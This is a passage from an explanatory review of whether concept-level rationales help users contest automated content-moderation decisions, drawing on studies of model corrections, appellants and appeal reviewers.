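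Correcting a wrong concept value can make a decision worse. Suppose a satirical post names a group and makes a dehumanising comparison. The toy model has no concept for satire, but it wrongly labels the post as quoting someone to condemn them. With G = 1, D = 1 and Q = 1, the score is −2, and the post rightly stays up, but only because of this error. A reviewer who checks the values would correct Q to 0, since the post quotes nobody. The score would then rise to 1, and the model would remove a permitted post.

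Verghese and colleagues first measured such effects on simulated data with five known concepts and up to 15 hidden ones. They tried all 120 orders in which someone could correct the five known concepts. Without special training, 84% of these sequences raised the average error above its starting level at some point. Both the harm after all five corrections and the share of harmful sequences increased with the importance of the hidden concepts.

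They then used the bird photographs, with 80 different lists of 50 concepts and 512 random orders of correction. With Espinosa Zarlenga's training step, correcting all 50 concepts slightly reduced the average error, but 91.2% of the sequences still passed through a harmful point. Verghese and colleagues added a second training penalty that applies whenever correcting one more concept increases the error. This reduced the share of sequences with a harmful point to 51.4%, and the average size of the worst increase from 0.0054 to 0.0004 on their error scale. The models' accuracy stayed at about 78%.

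The 91.2% figure counts a sequence if even one of its 49 intermediate points is slightly harmful, so it isn't the chance that a single correction backfires. The errors are also averaged over many photographs and don't show what happened to any one of them. The experiment doesn't show how often correcting one wrong finding reverses one wrong decision, which is the number that matters to an appellant. Appellants also dispute the findings that count against them rather than choosing at random, and Verghese and colleagues list the gap between random and realistic orders as a limitation of their work.

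Part of the problem is that changing one concept while leaving related concepts or the side channel as they were may give the predictor a combination of values that wasn't in its training data. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design in which the hidden values change along with the corrected concept. The model learns which concepts and hidden values tend to rise and fall together, and uses these correlations to update everything the reviewer didn't change. In tests on bird and animal photographs, including some with lists cut to 22 and 9 concepts, the design predicted better than competing models while still responding to corrections.

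In the bus example, correcting Q could then also lower a hidden value that had made removal more likely, which would help this user. But that update is based on what is usually true of similar posts, not on evidence about this one, and neither the user nor the reviewer can see the update.

### What the dispute means for appeals

An appellant needs a true correction to change the decision when it should, and needs the notice to disclose what the decision depended on. Most of the argument about benign leakage concerns the effect of corrections, but a model can respond well to corrections even if the notice doesn't disclose what the decision depended on.

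In one experiment, Espinosa Zarlenga took an ordinary opaque network and assigned a concept to each of 22 units in one of its last layers, without training those units to predict the concepts. During training he overwrote the units with the concepts' true values and penalised wrong decisions. The finished network responded well to corrections, although its other units could still carry any information. A platform could therefore show that correcting "quoted to condemn" usually restores a post without showing that the concept list explains why the post came down.

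Leaky models can still be the right choice for moderation. If a stricter model wrongly removes many more posts, the people who wrote them are worse off, even if their notices explain the decisions more faithfully. Many users never appeal, and for them accuracy matters more than explanation. This is a strong argument for a leaky model, provided that the accuracy gain is real and the platform doesn't present the list of concepts as complete.

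The size of the gain in moderation is uncertain. In the bird experiment it was about 26 points, but the researcher had deliberately shortened the concept list. In the adjective model of Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues, a side channel added only about one point. The long list of adjectives may cover most of what matters, or the adjective scores, which are soft values, may already have been leaking what the list left out.

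Leakage also matters less when a reviewer applies the policy to the post directly instead of rerunning the model, because it then affects only which issues the notice leads the user to contest.

### Tests to run before showing concepts to users

Almost all of this evidence comes from simulated numbers or from images of knees, handwritten digits, birds, animals, everyday objects and computer-generated shapes. None of these studies measured leakage in a moderation classifier. In the usual version of the bird data, each species has its own fixed profile of concepts, so the full list of concepts determines the species. No such list determines whether a post is hateful, which suggests that leakage would help a moderation model more. But a moderation model often chooses between two outcomes rather than 200 species, so it may need less hidden information. The bird results don't settle how much a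 moderation model leaks, but a platform could test its own model on its own posts.

1. **Recompute decisions from the notice.** The platform replaces each internal value with the yes-or-no answer it would display, switches off any side channel, and counts how many decisions change. Every change is a case in which the displayed list doesn't account for the decision. This test would catch the version of the bus post in which all three findings are true. It would miss the original version, because the score falls from 4.2 to 1 and the post stays down.
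2. **Correct one finding at a time.** The platform collects posts that it removed wrongly because of one misread concept, corrects only that concept, and counts how many posts the model restores. It should compare the results across dialects and languages. The original bus post fails here.
3. **Look for leaked information.** Using posts with known concept answers, the platform trains the two classifiers that Makonnen and colleagues describe. It can also check whether the internal values reveal an author's dialect more accurately than the true concept answers do.
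4. **Estimate how complete the list is.** Havasi and colleagues define a completeness score, C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x). It is the share of the available information about the decision y that the concepts c supply, where x is the input. A score of 1 means that the list omits nothing relevant. If the concepts supplied 0.6 bits and the whole post 0.8 bits (invented figures), the score would be 0.75.

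The first test needs no new labels, so a platform could run it on every removal before sending the notice. If the displayed concepts alone would have led to a different decision, the platform could send the post to a human reviewer instead of giving the user reasons that don't support the removal.

The other tests require people to label concepts in a sample of posts, which is expensive. For the correction test, the sample should consist of removed posts, since those are the ones users appeal, and it should include some that the platform removed correctly. A model that restores the bus post after a true correction to Q is useful only if it also keeps real attacks removed when a reviewer confirms the findings about them.

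## Studies of people who contest decisions

A platform can test a model without involving users, but it can't learn that way what people do with a list of concepts. Researchers who ask whether an appeal process works have measured several different things under that heading. Four outcomes matter for contestation:

- feeling fairly treated;
- choosing to appeal;
- naming the right error;
- winning.

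Any of these can occur without the others. The person who wrote the bus post might feel respected by a clear notice but give up anyway. Or they might write an angry appeal about censorship, never mention the quotation, and win because the reviewer rereads the post.

A notice can improve one outcome while making another worse. Suppose a platform wrongly removes 1,000 posts (all figures here are invented). Of the affected users, 400 appeal, and half of them name the right error. Appeals that name it succeed 60% of the time and the rest succeed 20% of the time, so the platform restores 160 posts. A new notice then raises the share of appellants who name the error to 75%, but it sounds so authoritative that only 300 people appeal, and the platform restores 150 posts. Appellants now understand their cases better and the reversal rate has risen from 40% to 50%, but ten fewer wrongly removed posts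 are restored.

### Feeling fairly treated

Most experiments measure participants' perceptions, usually with questionnaire ratings. In *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) ran a large online experiment on contesting social media moderation. They compared several appeal designs with a version without an appeal, and measured how fair, accountable and trustworthy participants found the automated decisions and how much control participants felt they had. None of the appeal designs improved these perceptions.

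This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes a better form will restore users' trust. An appeal process could correct many errors and still leave people feeling powerless, so the result doesn't show that appeals are useless.

In *Configuration and control in social media systems*, Vaccaro (2020) found that settings for adjusting what a platform shows made users more satisfied whether or not the settings worked. A concept list could have the same effect if users like being told what the system found, even when the findings are false or correcting them would change nothing.

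Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, found a more positive effect of the right to contest, though in lending rather than moderation. In their preregistered study, 267 participants read about a fictional loan approval process. The descriptions varied in whether they included an explanation, human oversight and a right to contest the decision. The researchers also randomly assigned participants to a loan for a holiday or a home, to test whether higher stakes mattered.

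Participants rated two kinds of fairness separately. Informational fairness concerns what people are told about a decision. Procedural fairness concerns the process, including whether people have a voice in it, whether it treats everyone consistently and whether mistakes can be corrected. Explanations improved ratings of informational fairness, and the right to contest improved ratings of procedural fairness. Both kinds of fairness contributed to the overall impression of fairness, but the study found no sign that they reinforced each other. It also found no evidence that human oversight or the stakes affected either kind.

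Vaccaro and colleagues had participants write appeals, while Yurrita and colleagues had them read about a process in which someone could contest the outcome. This difference might explain why the two experiments conflict over appeals. People may rate a right to contest more highly when they read about it than when they use it. Some exploratory results from the loan study fit this explanation, since participants sometimes still rated their voice and influence over the outcome poorly when the process included appeals.

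The loan study gave participants no mistake to find, which is the more important limitation for concept-level rationales. Participants rated whether they thought the process could correct errors, and a notice could raise those ratings without helping anyone identify an error. Yurrita and colleagues also discuss earlier work by Schoeffer and colleagues, in which explanations of outcomes made people feel better informed but led them to question the procedure. A platform that judged notices by satisfaction might count this questioning as a failure, even though it could help someone whose post was removed by mistake begin a successful appeal.

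People's sense of fairness also depends heavily on whether they like the result. Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) showed US Facebook users moderation decisions and attributed each one to paid contractors, algorithms, expert panels or juries of users. Participants considered expert panels more legitimate than algorithms or juries, but their agreement with the decision mattered more than the process behind it. In an experiment where every participant loses, even a well-designed appeal is therefore likely to get poor ratings.

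People affected by a decision generally prefer to have a human, rather than an algorithm, review their appeal. *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review* (Lyons, Miller and Velloso, 2023) proposes that this is because a human seems easier to influence. In its online study, people with a stronger desire for control over their lives had a stronger preference for human review. If this explanation is right, the preference is weak evidence that human reviewers are more accurate, because a user who meant an insult would want a persuadable reviewer as much as a user who quoted it to condemn it.

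### What people write in their appeals

Participants' written appeals in the Vaccaro experiment may be more informative than their ratings. Some people contested the decision itself, but they also objected to the goal of moderating content, the use of automation and the inconsistency of the system as a whole.

Only the first kind of objection fits a list of concepts. Someone who believes that a platform shouldn't police speech isn't disputing a particular finding, even if every finding is wrong. A complaint about inconsistency, such as "other people posted the same thing", is stronger than it sounds, but it can show that the platform made a mistake about one of the posts without showing which one. Freiesleben and colleagues identified the same weakness in counterfactuals.

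A concept list might move more appellants towards the first kind of objection by giving them a specific statement to deny. That would probably help the person who wrote the bus post, whose best argument is about one finding. It could also hide complaints the platform needs to know about, particularly if the form lets users dispute only the listed concepts. The experiment doesn't test either possibility, because the objections people raised were described but not scored against a known error.

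### Who appeals and who gets through

The number of appeals is a poor test of a notice, because it combines people who had a good case with people who didn't. Appeals would fall if a notice discouraged only the second group, which would be an improvement, but they would also fall if it discouraged everybody.

For some users, the appeals process is itself an obstacle. Are's *'Dysfunctional' appeals and failures of algorithmic justice in Instagram and TikTok* examines how people who had lost content or accounts experienced the two platforms' automated appeals, concentrating on the barriers they met when trying to recover them. These users worked in or posted about activism, sex work, sex education and LGBTQIA+ self-expression. A more precise notice would do little to help a person whose appeal never reaches anyone able to consider it.

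A large field experiment on Reddit provides rare evidence about what happens when appealing takes more effort. In a community with more than 29 million users, researchers randomly assigned some appellants to a process that required more information from them before a moderator looked at the case. Over four months, moderators saw only 30% of the initial appeals from that group and less than 10% of those with toxic wording. They still granted roughly as many appeals from that group as from the control group.

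This suggests that the extra step mostly removed appeals that would have failed anyway. That is encouraging for asking users to identify the finding they dispute, which would also take some effort. But when volunteer moderators grant an appeal, it doesn't always mean that the original decision was wrong. They often use appeals to readmit people who now accept the rules, so an apology may succeed where an argument about an error would not. Different people could also have won their appeals even though the totals were equal, for instance if the process favoured confident writers over people with equally good cases.

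### What Reddit users do after a removal

Other research on Reddit tracks users' later posting instead of their appeals. Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019), in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, studied how users behaved after receiving explanations for removals. Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, cite that work as evidence that explanations can improve engagement and perceived fairness. They add that users who keep posting may have accepted the rules or may have learned how to get around them.

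Their own study covers 11.8 million moderation events that affected 9.3 million Reddit users between January 2021 and December 2025. In each event, a moderator account had left a comment that explained a removal and named the user. The researchers sorted these accounts into bots, shared team accounts and personal accounts, relying on usernames, and then estimated the probability of three responses:

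- *Self-censorship* is a drop in posting steeper than that of about 95% of users.
- *Resistance* is an unusually high rate of further moderation.
- *Compliance* is the absence of both.

Messages from bots were associated with the most compliance and the least self-censorship. Average compliance, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.078 higher after a bot's message than after a team account's and 0.045 higher than after a personal account's. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people take an automated message less personally.

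The result is relevant to platforms that worry about admitting to automation in their notices. But bots wrote 86% of the explanations, and about half of all explanations concerned account problems, such as a new account or too little "karma" (Reddit's measure of how other users have rated someone's posts). Few users could have had much to dispute about the age of their accounts. Only about 1% of explanations concerned harmful or illegal content. The bots' advantage persisted in every category and was larger for serious violations, but the study is observational, and moderators may use bots for different kinds of cases even within a category.

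All three measures treat the removal as correct, which is a more basic problem for contestation. Suppose the person who wrote the bus post keeps reporting insults in order to condemn them, and a faulty filter keeps removing the posts. That person would count as "resistant". If they stopped quoting what people say and wrote something vaguer, the change would count as "compliance". A platform that chose its notices to maximise compliance could end up favouring explanations that teach people to work around its mistakes.

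Longer, more elaborate explanations were associated with more resistance, and the association was almost five times as strong for harmful or illegal content as for account problems. Explanations with more causal reasoning were associated with less resistance. Zhou and colleagues think that a long justification signals how serious the matter is and provokes a reaction against it. The link between length and resistance could also arise because moderators write more to people they expect to cause trouble again.

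Under either interpretation, it is unclear whether a list of concepts would provoke people, because such a list is short but still gives reasons. The study also can't be used to compare explained removals with unexplained ones, because every removal in it came with an explanation. Zhou and colleagues suggest that team accounts make an appeal feel impossible, but they didn't measure appeals.

### What users ask for

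Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Contestability For Content Moderation*, asked people to design better ways to contest moderation decisions. They held nine two-hour online workshops in June 2020 with 33 participants from three groups that moderation had harmed: people of color, LGBTQ+ people and artists. About two thirds had experienced moderation themselves or heard about a friend's experience.

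Each workshop began with a true story, one of which resembled the bus post. Francie Latour was shopping for groceries when a man shouted a racist epithet at her two young sons. She described the incident on Facebook, quoting the man. Within 20 minutes Facebook had deleted the post, with a brief message that it violated the platform's standards. A notice with the finding "quoted to condemn: no" would have shown her at once what she and Facebook disagreed about.

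Participants then listed the qualities on which they would grade a platform. Twenty of the 33 named something related to inclusivity, 19 named some form of competence and 14 mentioned communication, most often transparency. One complained that Instagram tells people they have broken a code of conduct without saying what they did or "how to avoid this in the future". That participant wanted recourse as well as grounds to contest a decision, but following recourse advice would have required Latour to leave out the words she wanted people to hear about.

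The researchers also had participants list the advantages and drawbacks of four ways to contest a decision: the existing "request review" button, a structured form, a community forum, and a professional agent who would argue for the user. The structured form would tell users what kinds of information the decision takes into account, so they wouldn't have to work this out from a long policy document.

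Such a form asks the user for the facts that matter, whereas a concept list reports what the system found. For the bus post it might ask, "Were you repeating someone else's words?" This would work even if the system had no concept for quotation, in which case a concept list would leave the quotation out. The form would also work with an opaque classifier. However, it suggests the same excuse to a user who meant the insult, and unlike a concept list, it doesn't show what the system got wrong.

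Participants' own designs mainly called for better representation of groups like theirs, better communication, and more compassion from the platform. Vaccaro's dissertation describes the needs slightly differently and includes help with argument and access, so even people who understood the problem wanted help making their case.

These were small workshops with volunteers, and Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that the stories probably influenced what participants valued. Everyone had just read about clearly objectionable removals. People who face an ambiguous removal, or who don't know that the platform made a mistake, might want something else from a notice.

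Another case from the paper shows why winning an individual appeal can be too narrow a goal. Facebook once required people to use their real names, and its automated systems repeatedly suspended Native Americans with surnames such as Lone Hill or Brown Eyes. Lance Brown Eyes had a good idea of what had gone wrong without a detailed rationale, and Facebook let him restore his name. Many other people also appealed, but the company did not change the systems until the community went to the press.

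Interviews about a public-sector system point to similar needs. For *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita Semperena, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes and had different levels of knowledge about AI. The interviews used a scenario in which an algorithm helps detect illegal holiday rentals. The interviewees asked for cooperation in making sense of a decision, support in contesting it and a clear account of who was responsible for what.

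A concept list partly meets the first request. It shows a homeowner, or the person who wrote the bus post, what the system found, but it gives them no way to discuss whether the finding is reasonable. It also doesn't identify who chose the threshold or approved the training data. Yurrita Semperena and colleagues conclude that contesting a decision involves cooperative work, and they call for ways to support collective as well as individual action. People's requests in interviews are only a guide to what would help them. They may overestimate how much they would use an explanation, or ask for reassurance when a blunt statement of the system's finding would help them more.

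### Which outcomes the studies measured

| Study | What the researchers recorded | Outcome it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccaro and colleagues, appeal experiment | Ratings of fairness, accountability, trustworthiness and control; the objections people wrote | Feeling fairly treated |
| Yurrita and colleagues, loan experiment | Ratings of informational, procedural and overall fairness | Feeling fairly treated |
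| Pan and colleagues | Perceived legitimacy of four decision makers | Feeling fairly treated, indirectly |
| Lyons and colleagues, review study | Preference for human or algorithmic reviewers | Feeling fairly treated, indirectly |
| Reddit field experiment | Appeals that reached moderators; appeals granted | Choosing to continue an appeal; winning |
| Zhou and colleagues | Later posting and later removals | None of the four |
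| Vaccaro and colleagues, workshops | Values and proposed designs | None directly |
| Yurrita Semperena and colleagues, interviews | Needs that people described | None directly |

The table doesn't include the third outcome, naming the right error, which a concept-level rationale should affect most directly. A list of the system's findings should help a user see that it missed a quotation, but has no obvious effect on how generous reviewers are or how easy the appeal form is to find. No published experiment appears to have given appellants such a list and scored whether they found the wrong entry.

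### How to test whether appellants find the error

The closest available design comes from research on question answering. *QED* (2020) breaks down the reasoning behind an answer into steps a person can follow, and tests whether seeing those steps helps people catch mistakes. Raters received a question, a passage of text and a highlighted answer, then judged whether the answer was correct and said how confident they were. Some raters also saw an explanation.

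The test used 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers. To make it hard, the researchers took the incorrect answers from a model's actual mistakes and the correct ones from questions that the same model had failed to answer correctly. They told raters that the system was wrong about half the time. The test is a better measure than a fairness rating because each judgement is either right or wrong.

The raters' task still differs from an appeal. They judged whether an answer was wrong, while someone appealing a decision usually already believes it is wrong and has to work out why. The raters also had no stake in the result. And the researchers wrote the explanations by hand to imitate a hypothetical model, so the study couldn't show what happens when an explanation misstates how a real system reached its answer. Separate experiments with misleading explanations address that problem.

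An experiment on moderation could keep the known answers but give each participant a removed post to defend, along with either the name of the rule it allegedly broke or a list of concepts. In some cases the list would contain one wrong finding, and in others the removal would be correct. Participants would write an appeal, and independent judges would score whether it identified the error. The appeal would be free text because a participant who only had to tick one of three findings would choose the right one a third of the time by guessing.

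The experiment should also pay participants whenever they get the post restored, even if the removal was correct, so that they have a reason to deny true findings, as real appellants do.

The results could not be judged without the correct removals. Majumdar and colleagues considered about 16% of the labelled Bluesky posts they examined acceptable. Suppose 16 of 100 removed posts were also acceptable, and every user appealed. Suppose also, using four invented rates, that showing concepts raised the share of wrongly treated users who named the error from 40% to 70%, and the share of other users who made a convincing false denial from 10% to 30%. Reviewers would then see about five more appeals that identified a real error, and about 17 more that falsely denied a correct finding. Whether the platform should show the concepts would depend on how well its reviewers could tell these two kinds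 of appeal apart.

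## Studies of the reviewers who decide appeals

A reviewer handling the bus post could see the post alone, the post with the user's argument, or both plus the concepts the model found. Researchers have tested whether such extra information improves decisions, but mostly with people making first decisions, and often outside moderation, so the results need some adjustment before they apply to appeals.

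### How an appeal differs from a first review

An appeal starts from a decision that a user says is wrong, unlike a first review, which starts from a post that a user or a program has only flagged.

The mix of cases also differs from that in appeals. Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, gave professional moderators posts, 90% of which broke the rules, to imitate their normal queue. A moderator who marked every post as a violation would have been right 90% of the time. Platforms in the EU reverse about 30% of the decisions users contest, so a reviewer who rejected every appeal would leave far more mistakes uncorrected.

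In a first review, the reasons for a removal help the moderator find the violation. An appeal reviewer instead needs to know what the first decision missed, and a list of the model's findings may only direct attention back to the evidence for removal. For the bus post, the finding "quoted to condemn: no" at least identifies the disputed issue, which a model with no concept for quotation couldn't do.

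### Explanations that save time and explanations that cost it

Calabrese and colleagues recruited 25 Snapchat moderators, each of whom judged 2,400 posts from a research dataset. The moderators saw a third of the posts as text only, a third with the policy rule that the post supposedly broke, and a third with tagged phrases, which is close to a concept-level rationale with highlighting. In a post comparing immigrants to parasites, for example, the word "immigrants" carried the tags "target" and "protected characteristic", and the comparison carried the tag "dehumanising comparison".

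Showing the rule had no effect on speed. The tags saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of the average 18.14 seconds. Nine moderators became significantly faster with tags and three became slower. All three had started with the tagged posts, when they were still getting used to the material. Afterwards, 84% of the moderators said they preferred the tags. Most said they had looked at the rule text only when in doubt, while 60% had used the tags consistently.

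Neither kind of explanation significantly changed the moderators' accuracy, even on posts that broke no rule and posts shown with a wrong explanation, so these professionals weren't noticeably misled. However, crowdworkers labelled the dataset, and some of the moderators' apparent errors may be errors in the labels. The explanations were also better than a real system could have supplied. Calabrese and colleagues used edited human annotations because the best model then available for producing such tags had an F1 score of only about 53%.

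Saving a second per post matters in a queue of millions, but it matters much less on appeal, where the reviewer's job is to recheck a decision that a faster process may have got wrong.

*BiasX* (2023) describes an experiment meant to make people think harder when they judge posts. In it, 454 crowdworkers judged 30 posts. Ten were easy, ten were subtly toxic, and ten were harmless posts that a toxicity classifier had misjudged. The misjudged posts resemble the appeals that ought to succeed. Some participants saw no explanation, and some saw only the name of the group that the post targeted. Others saw a sentence, written by the researchers or by GPT-3.5, that stated the prejudice a post implied or said why the post was harmless.

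The researchers' sentences raised accuracy by 7.2 percentage points on the subtly toxic posts and 7.7 points on the misjudged harmless ones, although the paper reports the second result more cautiously. Participants who saw these sentences took four to five seconds longer per post. Those who saw only the name of the group also took about four seconds longer, but they were no more accurate, and more of them found the task mentally demanding. A finding such as "names a protected group: yes" may therefore be a poor aid by itself, since the reviewer still has to work out what follows from it.

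GPT-3.5's explanations were wrong for four of the ten subtly toxic posts, and on these posts they raised accuracy by only 2.4 points. In one case GPT-3.5 described a toxic statement as harmless. Only 39.8% of participants who read that explanation judged the statement correctly, compared with 55.4% of those without an explanation.

The opposite mistake matters more in appeals, where users have lost posts that the system wrongly judged harmful. GPT-3.5 explained only one of the ten harmless posts incorrectly, so the experiment provides little evidence about how reviewers respond to a false accusation. The Snapchat study provides more evidence, and its result was reassuring, but its participants enforced such policies professionally.

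### When people can correct the concepts

A platform could also let reviewers correct the concepts. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of correction in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, with 12 dermatology specialists and 104 people playing blackjack. Most participants had a slider for each concept, and moving one updated the model's suggestion.

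Each of the 12 specialists diagnosed ten skin images using a model with 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale". Seven of them used sliders to adjust the concepts. They made about three adjustments per adjusted image, to two or three different concepts. Nearly half of the adjustments looked like experiments with the model rather than corrections, and only 14 of 93 changed its diagnosis.

When specialists didn't use the sliders, they agreed with the model 82% of the time, although it was right about only 70% of the images. When they did use them, they agreed with its original diagnosis 66% of the time. This lower agreement didn't lead to better diagnoses. Specialists who used the sliders were right 78.6% of the time, and the others were right 78.0% of the time.

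In the blackjack study, the concepts described the cards, such as the total of the player's hand. Of the 52 players given sliders to adjust the concepts, 23 used them, making about four adjustments per move across two or three concepts. On those moves, agreement with the model rose from 77% for its first suggestion to 83% for its last. Accuracy didn't rise significantly. Simply showing the concepts seemed to help, raising accuracy from 84.6% to 91.0% with a good model and from 78.1% to 81.4% with a worse one, though the combined effect was only just statistically significant.

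Agreement is therefore a poor measure of whether a reviewer's tool works. A reviewer who moves sliders until the model's suggestion makes sense may become more confident in it without becoming more accurate. But the study had few specialists, and participants chose whether to use the sliders, so users and non-users may have differed in other ways.

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* They criticise the earlier test for using sliders for yes-or-no concepts and for having no group of specialists who worked without help. Their 705 participants either classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent or sorted photographs of sparrows into two species. Each person judged ten items, and the model was right about eight of them.

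| Help from the model | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| The suggested answer only | 81% | 79% |
| The answer and six concepts | 83% | 82% |
| The same, with concepts that people could correct | 83% | 83% |

Showing people the model's concepts raised their accuracy above unaided work in both tasks, but overall it didn't help significantly more than showing the answer alone. On emails that the model misclassified, the most relevant case for appeals, people who saw only the model's answer got 55% right, while people who also saw its concepts got 68%. This suggests that a list of concepts can help someone notice a wrong decision, but the difference barely reached significance, and the bird task didn't reproduce it.

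Correcting concepts helped with the birds but not with the emails. On bird photographs where participants changed at least one concept, they were right 88% of the time, compared with 79% on the rest. For the emails, the figures were 82% and 83%. Bogani and colleagues think corrections work best when the task is unfamiliar and the concepts are easy to check. A striped chest is either visible or not, but whether an email creates "time pressure" is a matter of judgement. The concept "quoted to condemn" is much more like "time pressure", so the email results are probably the better guide to moderation.

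People also left most errors uncorrected. They changed 22% of the wrong concept values in the emails and 33% of those in the bird photographs, and about a third of the people who could make corrections never made any. Some may have spotted an error and chosen a different answer without entering the correction. Still, a platform that reruns its model after an appeal can't assume that a reviewer will find and fix the wrong value unprompted. An appellant who names the wrong value would make it much easier for the reviewer to find and fix.

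### Blind and informed review

All of this depends on reviewers judging the model's findings on their merits. The findings may instead anchor reviewers, pulling their judgement towards the model's. The clearest way to check is to have people review the same items with and without the findings. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for moderation appeals, but *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026) reports one for AI-generated video advertisements.

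In one study, reviewers checked each scene of 60 advertisements for errors in how the product looked. With AI findings on the screen, a majority of reviewers marked the product as wrong in 58% of scenes. Two people who reviewed the same advertisements with the findings hidden marked an average of 26%. One of them had also taken part in the first round two weeks earlier, and marked 57% of scenes with the findings visible and 19% without them.

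The gap between blind and informed reviews doesn't show which were better. Reviewers may have missed real defects when the AI's findings were hidden, and the returning reviewer marked fewer and fewer scenes as the blind session went on. But reviewers still found far fewer problems in blind reviews that lasted at least as long as a typical informed one. Reviewers who saw the AI's findings didn't accept them all, and rejected 153 of the 187 about pronunciation.

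However, the reviewers accepted 75% of the AI's findings about products. In a separate set of scenes that people had labelled without seeing any AI findings, only 46% of the AI's product findings were correct. The two sets probably had different numbers of defects, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Agarwaal and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the acceptance was due to excessive trust. The tool's design may also have encouraged acceptance, because it automatically copied accepted findings into the reviewer's answer.

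If seeing the label "dehumanising comparison: yes" had a similar effect on appeal reviewers, they would find more violations and restore fewer posts. Some of those extra violations would be real. But the user is appealing because the system may have flagged a violation that isn't there, and a reviewer who starts from the system's finding is not giving an independent second opinion.

AI advice also influences experts. In an experiment reported in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made one assessment on their own and then another with AI advice. In the second, they gave the advice almost as much weight as their own first judgement. The advice influenced them more under time pressure, which moderators usually face too.

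Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026) describes a study in which 228 experienced evaluators of innovation proposals made worse decisions when the AI explained its recommendations than when it only gave them. According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, the difference was largest when the AI recommended rejection. The explanations made evaluators more willing to reject weak proposals but also led them to reject more good ones. A reviewer who reads a persuasive case for removal might likewise catch more real violations but also uphold more wrongful removals.

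One remedy is to have the reviewer assess the post and the user's argument and record a judgement before seeing the model's concepts. The pathology result suggests that reviewers would still shift towards the model's judgement, but the platform could compare their judgements from before and after and send any reversals to a second reviewer. It could also measure the effect of the concepts by randomly assigning appeals to review with or without them and having a panel decide the right answer for a sample from each group.

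### Showing reviewers what the first decision missed

Instead of hiding information, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *ComplLLM*, trained a language model to pick out facts that an earlier decision had not taken into account. They tested it with 232 people, who judged whether conversations between a person and a chatbot were toxic. Participants saw each conversation with the verdict of one demographic group of annotators, and predicted the majority verdict of all annotators. Appeals are similar in that the reviewer sees a post and an earlier decision, and has to decide whether to follow that decision.

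Participants were right 49.8% of the time with no further help. Showing them features that generally predict toxicity, chosen without regard to the earlier verdict, didn't improve accuracy (48.0%), and neither did showing them another AI's verdict (48.2%). Showing them facts chosen to complement the earlier verdict raised accuracy to 60.9%.

Telling a reviewer that the bus post "names a protected group" adds nothing to the case for removal, which already relied on that finding. The reviewer could change their mind if told that "the next sentence criticises the passengers for staying silent". This is a good argument for showing reviewers the evidence against a removal as well as the findings behind it.

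Accuracy of 61% is still low, and the participants were not moderators. The system also learned from conversations for which the researchers already had the majority verdict. A platform would need an equally reliable record of its own past mistakes, which reversed appeals alone can't provide.

### More information from the appellant

Appellants can also supply information missing from the first decision, and they have a strong reason to do so. The Reddit field experiment that made appealing harder, *AppealMod* (Atreja, Im and colleagues, 2023), tested one way of asking them for it. The researchers built the system with volunteer moderators, who said that talking to banned users sometimes revealed a mistake, such as a joke that a moderator had not understood.

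The experiment covered 880 appeals against permanent bans from r/pics, a community for sharing pictures. The researchers randomly assigned 438 users to the normal process, in which moderators saw every message at once. A bot sent the other 442 a form, and moderators saw appeals only from those who completed it. The form asked them to describe what they had done and the rule that led to the ban, say how they might behave in future, and pick which of five sample comments the community should allow.

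| | Normal process | Form first |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals submitted | 438 | 442 |
| Appeals that moderators saw | 438 | 131 |
| Share of those that got a reply | 60% | 80% |
| Appeals granted | 48 | 42 |

Moderators granted 32% of the appeals they saw from the form group and 11% of those from the other group. People whose first message resembled past successful appeals were more likely to finish the form, which supports the idea that the form mainly discouraged weak cases.

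The similar totals are weaker evidence than they look. Among everyone who appealed, 11.0% succeeded with the normal process and 9.5% with the form. A rough 95% confidence interval for the form's effect runs from a gain of 2.5 percentage points to a loss of 5.5, so the experiment can't rule out that the form reduced successful appeals by as much as half.

The form also worked better for people who had broken a rule and regretted it than for people who had done nothing wrong. Someone banned for the bus post would have had to explain how they might behave differently in future, though their best answer was that they would do the same again.

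In the trial run, 11 of the 34 people who completed the form said they didn't know why they had been banned, although nearly all ban messages gave a reason. Atreja and colleagues responded by making appellants copy the reason into the form. A platform with concept-level rationales could similarly ask users to select the finding they dispute and quote the words in the post that contradict it. The reviewer would then check one specific claim, which is easier than searching a list for an error. The form would still need a free-text option for concepts missing from the list.

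### Whether reviewers want the reasons

Useful information has no effect if the reviewer doesn't open it. In Chan (2026), *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as loan officers and decided on real loans of $10,000. They could choose to see an AI's prediction of whether the borrower would default, and an explanation of that prediction. When an explanation showed that the AI penalised women or non-White borrowers, participants were more likely to override its profitable recommendation.

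Some participants got a fixed bonus of $0.50, while others got $1.00 only if the loan was repaid, according to *Preference for explainable AI*, Altiorem's summary of Chan's paper. Those whose bonus depended on repayment were more eager to see the predictions but 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanations. The avoidance faded when Chan presented the explanations as purely financial or hid the borrowers' demographics. This suggests that participants wanted to avoid learning that a profitable decision was unfair, rather than explanations in general.

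Moderators don't earn money from removals in this way, and most concept lists wouldn't expose discrimination. But a reviewer whose employer rewards fast decisions, or counts each reversal against a colleague, may also prefer not to learn that a removal was wrong. In a second experiment, Chan found that participants undervalued explanations even when the explanations would have made their decisions more accurate, so reviewers might rarely use an optional link to the model's concepts, whatever their incentives.

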